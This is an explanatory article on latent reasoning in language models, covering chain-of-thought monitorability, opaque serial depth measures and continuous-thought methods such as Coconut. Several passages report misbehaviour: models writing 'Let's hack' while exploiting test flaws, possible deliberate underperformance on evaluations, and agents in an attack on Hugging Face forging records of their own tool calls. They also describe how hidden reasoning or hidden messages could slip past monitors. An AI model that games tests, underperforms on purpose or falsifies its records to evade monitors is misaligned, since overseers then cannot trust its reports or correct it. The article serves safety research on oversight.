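# Latent reasoning and the move away from natural-language chains of thought

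## How language models reason in words, and what would count as a break

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numbers instead of in written words. The strongest language models of 2026 do much of their long reasoning in words. Before they answer a hard question, they write an often long text that works through the problem in more or less ordinary language. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes how a team at Google showed in 2022 that models could solve problems they previously couldn't if the prompt asked for step-by-step solutions. AI companies later trained models to reason like this at length without such a prompt. The purpose was to get better answers, and readability was a by-product, but safety researchers have come to rely heavily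 on being able to read the chain of thought.

Several lines of work could end the practice of reasoning in ordinary language. Some replace the written words with vectors (lists of numbers), some give a model more computation before each word, and some kinds of training may shift the words away from their usual meanings. Reasoning in a model's own vectors is informally called "neuralese". The term reached a wider public in September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI had built its Astra model to do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) explains the story for general readers. How much would be lost in such a change depends on what role the written words play now.

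### Tokens, layers and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. It turns each token into a list of 1,152 numbers and passes that list through 26 layers, each of which changes the numbers. These figures come from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). A token's list of numbers at a given layer is its hidden state, which holds what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again to produce the next one.

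Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In each layer, attention lets one token's hidden state take in information from the tokens before it. A feedforward network then works on each hidden state separately and does most of the computation. Attention uses results from the earlier tokens every time the model produces a new one, so the model stores them in the KV cache ("keys" and "values" are the vectors that attention uses to find and fetch information). The cache keeps each layer's results separate, so at layer 10 a new token can use information from the earlier tokens' hidden states as they entered layer 10, but nothing from higher layers.

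### One calculation, done twice

Suppose a model has to answer (36 + 59) × 4 − 17 without writing out any steps. It must do all the arithmetic in a single pass through its layers. Some layers must add 36 and 59 to get 95, later layers must multiply 95 by 4 to get 380, and layers after those must subtract 17 to get 363. If the model computes 95 too late, too few layers remain for the other steps, and it outputs a plausible number without finishing the calculation.

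With a chain of thought, the model first writes "36 + 59 = 95". The 95 is now part of the text, so on the next run it enters at the bottom layer like any other input and passes through every layer. The model then writes "95 × 4 = 380" and "380 − 17 = 363". Each of the three steps can use all the layers without sharing them with another step.

Researchers have observed the first of these steps inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any intermediate steps. One path through the model estimates the sum, another computes its exact last digit, and the two combine to give 95. So models can do arithmetic in their hidden states, although chains of steps are harder for them.

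Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied the shortest possible chain, which links two facts, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the researchers could first read the intermediate name from the hidden states at about layer 8 on average, and the final name at about layer 17. They then collected prompts where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them, copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, and let the computation continue. In up to 66% of these failures, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is generous because it counts a success if any pair of layers worked, but it still suggests that the second step had often been starting too late.

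Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the same limit across whole benchmarks. The study tested three small open models on GSM8K, school word problems that take two to eight steps, once with replies capped at 32 tokens and once with room to reason. The best of the three, Qwen-2.5-32B, got 39.9% right under the cap and 93.8% with a chain of thought. On ARC-Challenge, science questions that Kurtulush classed as needing little step-by-step work, the scores were 94.5% and 95.2%. The models' training data may have included some of those questions, which would inflate the capped score. Accuracy without written reasoning also fell steadily as the number of steps in a problem rose, while accuracy with it hardly changed. That trend is more informative than the scores themselves, because the models date from 2024 and their scores don't show what current models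 can do without written reasoning.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, turns this limit into a general argument. Information in a transformer can move up from one layer to the next and, through attention, sideways from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move down. Later tokens can use a result computed at layer 20 only from layer 21 up. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps, each depending on the one before, the model can carry out within its hidden states, however many tokens it processes. The model can return a result to the lower layers only by writing a token. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore go through the text at some point, and the chain of thought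 serves as the model's working memory.

Each token a model writes carries at most 18 bits of information back into the model, because it is a choice among 262,144 options, while the hidden state behind that choice has 1,152 numbers. Proposals to feed the hidden state back in as a "continuous thought" would let more information through. They would also let long chains of computation pass from later layers back to earlier ones without producing any text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this argument with a measure of the longest computation a model can do between readable states.

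There is real mathematical support for the claim that models must write out their reasoning on some problems, but it has limited bearing on practice. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers which have to answer immediately cannot solve any problem outside a certain class, and mathematicians think that many ordinary tasks, such as solving linear equations, lie outside it. But as Quanta Magazine points out, such results only rule out solutions that work perfectly in every case, and a model may still handle many particular cases well enough. A later theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, needs fewer assumptions, yet Kurtulush calculates that its guarantee of failure would apply to the models in the study only at physically impossible prompt lengths. The theory gives a reason to expect that written steps eventually become necessary, but only experiments can show how soon.

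The argument also leaves room for a good deal of unwritten work, because it limits how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing but sets no comparable limit on how much it can do in parallel at each step. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write only harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part in its hidden states, and that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning. They distinguish the need to think out loud, which comes from the architecture, from the tendency to do so, which models also show on easy tasks and which further training could remove.

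### Why people can read the text

A model's chain of thought could in principle be unintelligible to people. The model could use "table" to mean "subtract" and reason just as well. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it by pointing to the natural-language prior. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which requires it to use words more or less as people do, and this usage carries over to the chain of thought.

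Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two conditions for relying on it. Training should have pushed the text directly towards imitating human writing or satisfying human readers, and it should have pushed only weakly towards anything else. Modern reasoning models strain the second condition, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and this favours whatever text helps to reach them, readable or not. In March 2026 the three researchers judged that prediction of human text still shaped the chain of thought far more than this later training did, and that a large increase in reinforcement learning could reverse the balance. They also describe a test. Replace the chain of thought with a paraphrase that keeps its human meaning, and see whether the model still gets the answer. If performance drops, the model was probably using something in the text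 that human readers do not see. (Unfamiliar phrasing can hurt a model for dull reasons too, so experimenters first give it a little training on paraphrased text.)

Legibility is one of three properties of a chain of thought that are easy to confuse. A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow what it says, but legible text can still leave out the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model whose successive drafts read "The answer is 8" and "The answer is 7". Both drafts are easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from them why the answer changed.

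A model's text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation was legible, but Claude had not used that method. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also be unfaithful. In some cases, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but Anthropic's tracing tools showed no sign of any calculation.

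Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell relevant facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Korbak and colleagues cite examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" in their chains of thought when exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor that catches those words can detect the cheating even if the rest of the text is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. For misbehaviour of this sort, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Oversight relies on monitorability, which can survive a fair amount of unfaithfulness.

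### Three kinds of break, and slow drift

A representational break is a change after which the methods people used to interpret the states that carry a model's reasoning no longer work. Because the definition depends on which methods people have, a new method could repair a break. The definition also covers three different kinds of event.

In the first kind of break, vectors replace words. This is what most people mean by neuralese, and it removes the text that a monitor reads, though not necessarily the meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that people could still interpret the vectors if they stayed close to the ones a model already uses for ordinary tokens, but vectors that training had shaped only to solve hard problems would probably be opaque.

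In the second kind of break, the model keeps using ordinary words but their meanings shift. This is the easiest of the three to miss, because the chain of thought might look much the same as before, and the paraphrase test is designed to catch it. In an extreme version, the model never uses human words at all. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses models with an "abstract" chain of thought, made of discrete tokens that correspond to nothing in natural language. Such a model still writes one token at a time, as the argument from architecture requires, but a reader can't understand the tokens.

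The third kind involves concepts that have no human counterpart. If a model reasoned with one, even a flawless decoder would have no word to translate it into. This could happen even if the model wrote in plain English, using long descriptions or newly coined terms for the concept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one way a model could learn such concepts from human text. People write about the results of experiments, and those results depend on physical law, so a model that learns to predict the reports could in principle pick up regularities that no physicist has understood yet. They expect the effect to be small enough to neglect. However, *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on interviews with 25 experts, lists the extent and impact of non-human concepts among the open disputes.

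Monitoring can also weaken through slow drift, without a break. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and developers work constantly to lower it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models with lower perplexity also reason better without writing, and they conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If the trend holds, each generation of models will need to write down a little less, and a monitor will see a shrinking share of the reasoning. But the words that remain will keep their meanings, so the old methods will still work on them and researchers can track the loss from one model to the next. After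 a break, those methods may keep producing output that is wrong. The distinction between drift and a break is not perfectly clean, since meanings can also shift gradually.

All this would matter even if capability rose only in small steps, because researchers develop their methods for reading models on the models they have, and each method depends on the next model resembling the last in some particular respect. A monitor that reads English works only if the reasoning is in English. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, works only if those states keep encoding the same thing in the same way. A change of architecture or training could break both while test scores climbed smoothly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that current oversight depends on properties of today's systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to keep them, and that newer methods that might compensate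 are not yet mature enough. Taylor suspects that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode today". Taylor and colleagues therefore ask developers to name the properties that their safety claims depend on and to forecast whether those will last, because otherwise a safety argument can become invalid without anyone noticing.

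## Measuring how much a model can work out without words

According to the argument from architecture, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through text, but this leaves open how long the chain must be. Researchers have tried to estimate this length in two ways. They can calculate, from a model's design, the longest computation it could carry out between one readable word and the next, or they can test how hard a task the model can solve without writing any reasoning.

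### From layers to circuits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the model's design and call their measure opaque serial depth. To define it, they borrowed a measure from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much time and memory problems require. They didn't use layers, the obvious unit, because "layer" has no fixed definition, and relabeling one layer as two gives the model no new ability.

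A circuit, in this sense, breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates, with wires carrying numbers between them. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Depth counts only the work that has to happen in sequence, because gates that don't depend on each other's results can run simultaneously. If every gate had its own processor, the calculation would take time proportional to its depth. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, such as planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random.

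Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function, which may consist of several smooth pieces, to a single number. Every number has the same fixed precision. The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a very long calculation might count as shallow, because a circuit could be a giant table of the answers to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so in practice the researchers write down one circuit that works and count its depth, which is an upper bound on the network's depth.

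They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer has depth 2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by four weights in one parallel step, then adds the products. A gate can add only two numbers, so the addition takes two steps, one to add the products in pairs and one to add the two subtotals. ReLU takes one more step, so this layer has depth 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU, so its depth is 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

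Nine is a loose bound in this case. With a single input, the whole network is a piecewise linear function of one number, which would count as one gate under the rules. Large networks can't be simplified this way, but they still need depth for addition. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take 10 steps and a million take 20. Making a model wider therefore adds very little depth, while each extra layer adds the full depth of a layer.

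The researchers apply the measure to a language model by treating all the computation it does to answer a prompt as one large circuit. The circuit contains a copy of the network for each token the model writes, and each copy takes the earlier tokens as inputs. The researchers mark certain nodes (points in the circuit) as interpretable. Every interpretable node u is some function f_u of the interpretable nodes that come just before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u) in the circuit. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass through the layers, however long the chain of thought is.

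### Gemma 3 and the growth rates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Gemma 3 1B by hand. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has depth 169. The other four can attend to the whole text, and each has depth 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens into numbers and back adds 48, for a total of 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8. The results for the larger models in the family follow.

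| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The researchers also released a program that does the same count from a model's code in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and got a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, got 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably lower depth, but the comparison is rough because the example model also had only 28 layers and they measured it on texts of 512 tokens.

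Growth rates show the effect of a design change more clearly. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the size of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and C the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
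| Transformer with continuous thoughts | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with persistent black-box memory | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within a layer. An unreadable path through it can go up through L layers and across T tokens, so depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. With continuous thoughts, the path can also return from the top layer to the bottom and go up again at every step, which is why L and C multiply. Black-box memory consists of stored vectors that a model can read, process further and write back in later conversations, so any item in it could be the product of arbitrarily long hidden computation.

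The recurrent row needs a qualification because some networks that run recurrently can also be computed in parallel, and circuit depth depends on the function itself, not on how engineers run it. Mamba, an alternative to attention, is one such network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* therefore gives Mamba models only moderately more depth than comparable transformers. It treats Kimi-K3, a recent open model with a related mechanism, the same way, but describes the extra depth there as somewhat concerning.

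### Redwood's rule for readable states

The growth rates depend on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the node alone, or asking what training optimized the node to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, turned the second suggestion into a stricter rule in September 2026 and published a revised version in November. Redwood wanted a number that a company could calculate from the architecture and the training plan before training a model.

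Redwood counts a node as "natural-language-rooted", and therefore readable, under three conditions. Developers must first have trained the model to imitate media that people understand, such as prose, code, images and audio. The node must output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, except for a few with assigned meanings, such as the end-of-text marker. Finally, developers must not have altered the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

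This last condition closes a loophole. Someone could train one network to encode a model's hidden states as long passages of English and another to decode them, then route all the model's reasoning through the passages. Every intermediate state would be text, but the text would encode vectors, and its apparent meaning could be irrelevant.

Redwood also points out that these conditions rule out backpropagation through a readable node. Backpropagation is the part of training that works backwards through a network to find how each number should change. In current models it can't pass through a readable node, because the software picks one token from the vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly. A continuous thought is a list of numbers, so training can adjust it in whatever direction helps later layers, and nothing keeps the result close to a meaning people would recognise.

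For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden size d and a text of S tokens, Redwood gives an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The four log₂ d terms come from sums over the hidden state and vectors of related size, and the log₂ S term comes from attention, which adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. The 17 covers the remaining operations and some assumptions about typical proportions.

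For a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the model ran through all its layers four times before writing each token, as a looped model might, the depth would be 20,640, assuming each loop keeps its own KV cache. If early loops can read what later loops stored for previous tokens, depth grows with every token. If the original model instead had 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, the depth would be 5,160,000. By Redwood's count, no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

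The depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameter count, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be only about twice as deep. A switch to long chains of continuous thoughts would clearly stand out from this trend, but running a model's layers two or four times would not, because an ordinary model with more layers can be just as deep.

A depth figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was counted. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several in DeepMind's count. Redwood also packs two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number and runs some operations in parallel. Its figure for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Redwood therefore asks companies with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both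 calculated the same way.

### Judgement calls and garbled text

The two groups disagree about some designs, and their depth estimates can differ by a factor of 1,000. In one proposal, a model's next input is a weighted mixture of all the tokens it was considering, instead of the one it picked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind would count such mixtures as interpretable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and training has not changed. Redwood would not, because the model's original training did not include mixtures of tokens. A chain of 1,000 mixtures therefore has the depth of a single pass under DeepMind's measure and 1,000 times that under Redwood's. Assessments also differ for DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole block of text at once and passes vectors along with it. Redwood assigns it high depth, while *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes from a direct audit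 that it keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought.

A more serious weakness is that the measure treats garbled text like any other text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth by Redwood's rule would not change, because the tokens started out with human meanings. The measure can therefore detect when vectors replace words, but not when words lose their original meanings. Redwood Research openly accepts this limitation. Nobody can know before training how legible a chain of thought will be, so a measure that depended on legibility could not guide the decision about which model to train.

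Redwood considered adding a legibility requirement, but worried that this would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make the text less faithful or make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice. It also considered requiring models to pass the paraphrase test. This test is closer to what overseers care about, but it too can only be run once the model exists, and rewording already moderately reduces some current models' accuracy. Redwood recommends that companies measure the effect of paraphrasing anyway, separately from depth. Keeping the two measurements separate seems right, as long as nobody presents a low depth as evidence that the text is readable.

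In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. A model of low depth could learn this way from a model of high depth how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, a skill it might never have acquired alone. Measuring its depth would not reveal this skill, so Redwood wants companies to disclose when they train on the outputs of deep models.

The count can also overstate how much a model can work out without words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers twice in each layer, adding a depth of about 100 each time. Over 61 layers this adds about 12,200, the largest part of the model's depth. The rescaling uses no learned parameters and could hardly support any hidden reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and proposes to treat such cases as exceptions for now, since a company could justify one without revealing much about its design,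 though future cases may be less clear-cut.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Depth describes what a design permits, but a trained model may use little of it. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study by Gould, Ward and colleagues, measured how well models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 perform on 43 benchmarks when asked to answer without writing any reasoning. The tasks range from arithmetic, chess puzzles and science questions to spotting sabotage in another AI's work. On most of the public benchmarks, the model must answer with a single token, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

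Each task has an estimate of how long it takes a person. The researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as human time increases. The no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The method weights every benchmark equally, corrects for lucky guesses, and allows for errors in the human times. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, with an interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Across the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 373 days.

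GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon is an average over different kinds of task. People are slow at some that a model does almost instantly, such as recalling an obscure fact, and quick at others that need many small dependent steps. This variation explains part of the wide interval. It also means that the model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in three minutes. Nor is the horizon a measure of how long the model thinks silently.

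The study also found that, among open models, a 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers went with a doubling of the horizon. If that relation held generally, twice as many layers would mean about six times the horizon. But models with more layers usually also have more parameters, and often newer training data and methods, and any of these could be responsible. In the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, one of the study's researchers warns that the experiments had several confounders and that the team is not very confident in the exact number. The researcher also expects that running the same layers again would help less than adding new ones.

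In September 2026 members of the team tested GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model at the centre of the neuralese reports. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures on longer tasks to fit the curve reliably. The short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate dropped to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the saturated benchmarks, it was 9 minutes. They judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone.

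A commenter objected that the zeros on the imaginary benchmarks weren't based on any data. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some short puzzles (it solved 15% of the KenKen number puzzles), so it would surely fail some very long tasks. They added that even a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks would lower the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6. This is a good reason to believe that Astra's horizon has a limit, but it doesn't show where that limit is. Across the assumptions they tried, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

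The raw scores don't depend on such assumptions, and they leave little doubt that performance improved. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and from 63% to 100% on a task that requires following a chain of lookups. The team told Astra to answer from immediate recall, an instruction it had not given earlier models, and this may account for some of the difference.

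This jump complicates the use of depth as a proxy for hidden ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has stated that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out, however, that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. If the relation between layers and horizon holds even roughly, an increase of that size could matter a good deal.

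Factors other than depth also help. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics without written reasoning rose from 77% to about 89%. In an ordinary transformer, such filler adds almost no serial depth, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, which are not included in a depth count.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why companies should not ignore depth and test only ability. Nobody knows what a model can do without written reasoning before training it, and test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities. If they do too little, the model may not try or may deliberately underperform, but if they train it heavily on the test tasks, they may give it abilities it didn't have. In a companion proposal on what companies should disclose, Redwood Research calls depth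 an incomplete proxy and suggests well-run tests without written reasoning as an additional or alternative measure.

### How low a bound has to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued against relying on a depth bound at all. He imagined a company that uses looped transformers and reassures the public that the model still writes a token occasionally, with only a shallow circuit in between. Irving had put this kind of argument to experts in circuit complexity, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes their shared view that to get much out of a bound on depth, "you have to bound it *very low*". Irving calls a depth bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". He compares it to a company saying that it monitors the chain of thought without mentioning the error rate.

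The objection is consistent with the mathematics. Like the theorems on models that answer immediately, the results about shallow circuits don't prove that a circuit of depth 5,000, working on a text of ordinary length, can't plan a deception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite such results as motivation, but their paper doesn't specify what a model of a given depth can't do.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting operations. The essay assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform far more than a hundred elementary operations. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had earlier proposed that an AI relies primarily on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words. Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations per pass, which would allow 250 passes between words. By Redwood's approximation, however, GPT-3 (96 layers,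 a hidden size of 12,288 and a text length of 2,048) has a depth of about 8,000, so the same limit would allow only 12 passes, about a twentieth as many.

Irving's conclusion is still plausible, according to the essay, because of the relation between layers and horizon. If a 1.3-fold increase in layers can double what a model can work out without words, a handful of extra loops might be enough to matter. Defenders of the measure can answer that it is mainly useful for comparison. Redwood Research argues that even the known errors, such as the one for DeepSeek, are small compared with the increase that would follow if models stopped reasoning through words at every token. This answer works for the largest design changes, but it doesn't help decide whether a model with two or four times the usual depth can be safely monitored by reading its chain of thought.

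That would require knowing how much hidden reasoning it takes to defeat a monitor. Redwood argues that depth matters because the most worrying plans, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, seem to require developing and revising a strategy, which takes many dependent steps. A recent incident suggests that the amount needed may be smaller than researchers had assumed. OpenAI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, forged the records of their own tool calls. The essay's author concluded that a model needs only enough hidden reasoning to find a way of falsifying the record, not enough to work out a complete escape plan in one pass, because it can then do the rest of its thinking where no monitor looks. The author guesses that twice the depth of GPT-4 would not be enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but that 10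 or 20 times might be.

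## Feeding hidden states back in place of words

A model can reach 10 or 20 times the depth of an ordinary transformer without new layers by taking its hidden state as its next input, in place of a word, 10 or 20 times in a row. Researchers have built such models since at least 2024, mostly small ones, and mainly to save time and money. Written reasoning is slow, and many of its words do little more than keep the sentences grammatical.

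*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls these methods horizontal, because the model produces its vectors one after another, as it would words. Parallel methods refine a fixed set of vectors together. Vertical methods, such as looped transformers, do the extra computation inside the model without producing a separate thought.

### Seventeen bits against thousands of numbers

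The usual argument for feeding hidden states back is that a token carries very little of what the model has computed. In the model described in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a token is one of 100,352 options, so it conveys at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,352). The hidden state behind it takes up 24,576 bits (1,536 numbers at 16 bits each), more than a thousand times as many.

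This comparison exaggerates what the model loses, because later tokens can still attend to most of the earlier results through the KV cache. They can't feed those results back into the lower layers, which is why Wang and colleagues call the results "depth-frozen". The top layer's output is the only result that never enters the cache.

The hidden state also doesn't contain facts that are missing from the text. An ordinary transformer computes it from the tokens so far by a fixed calculation, so the model could in principle compute it again. Feeding it back saves the model from repeating work or using tokens to write the result down. This may be very useful, but counting bits doesn't measure the benefit.

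Finally, a number in the hidden state is useful only if later layers have learned to use it. During training, Wang and colleagues add random noise of up to 0.02 to each number, so that small errors don't build up when the model feeds the hidden state back hundreds of times. This also teaches the model not to rely on very small differences, so much of the nominal capacity goes unused.

### Coconut: removing the written steps one at a time

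The best-known method is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed it at Meta and tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it produces tokens as usual. A marker after the question switches it to latent mode, in which the software skips the choice of a token and passes the final hidden state straight to the bottom layer as the next input. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a second marker returns the model to language mode, and it writes the answer. (A small classifier that decided when to stop worked about as well as a fixed number.)

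Training such a model is difficult because nobody knows what the right vectors are. Hao and colleagues therefore started from written solutions and removed the steps gradually. In the earlier example, (36 + 59) × 4 − 17, the model first learns to write out all three steps. In the next stage, two vectors replace "36 + 59 = 95", and the model has to continue with "95 × 4 = 380". Training scores only the remaining text, but the error signal passes back through the vectors, so the model learns to put into them whatever helps it write the next line, presumably 95 in some form. Later stages replace the other steps, until the model produces only vectors between the question and the answer.

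The researchers tested this on GSM8K's school word problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote. Each ProsQA puzzle lists relations between invented categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The model has to follow a chain of relations to the right category while avoiding dead ends.

| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
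| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank "pause" tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, six continuous thoughts gave the model about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. The pause tokens, like the filler numbers in the Astra test, add positions but don't feed any results back to the bottom layer, so Coconut's 10-point advantage over them is good evidence that the feedback itself helped.

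On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did the blank tokens. Most of that gain must have come from the staged training. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck there. The model learned to reason in vectors only with written steps as a guide. When it had to discover useful vectors from questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model without any reasoning, as the last row of the table shows.

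### Several branches in one vector

A vector might keep several options open, whereas a written word commits the model to one. To check, Hao and colleagues interrupted the latent reasoning and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four invented categories. After one continuous thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. It would not have reached "rorpus" if it had committed to "lempus" after the first thought. The first distribution proves little by itself, though, because any language model spreads probability over several next words.

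Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a very small transformer could carry out such a search. Their task consists of a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, of which only one is within reach. In their construction, the continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every point v in V_c

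V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of those points, and u_v is the vector for point v. Suppose S links to A and B, A links to C, and B links to D. The first thought is the sum of the vectors for S, A and B, divided by √3. The second is the sum of all five vectors, divided by √5. It includes both the route through A and the route through B, with neither selected.

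Two layers are enough to get from one thought to the next. The first layer copies each link's two endpoints onto the marker that closes that link in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the point at the other end. A feedforward network then filters out weak noise and gives all the points equal weight. The model answers by choosing whichever of the two destinations has the stronger signal in the last thought.

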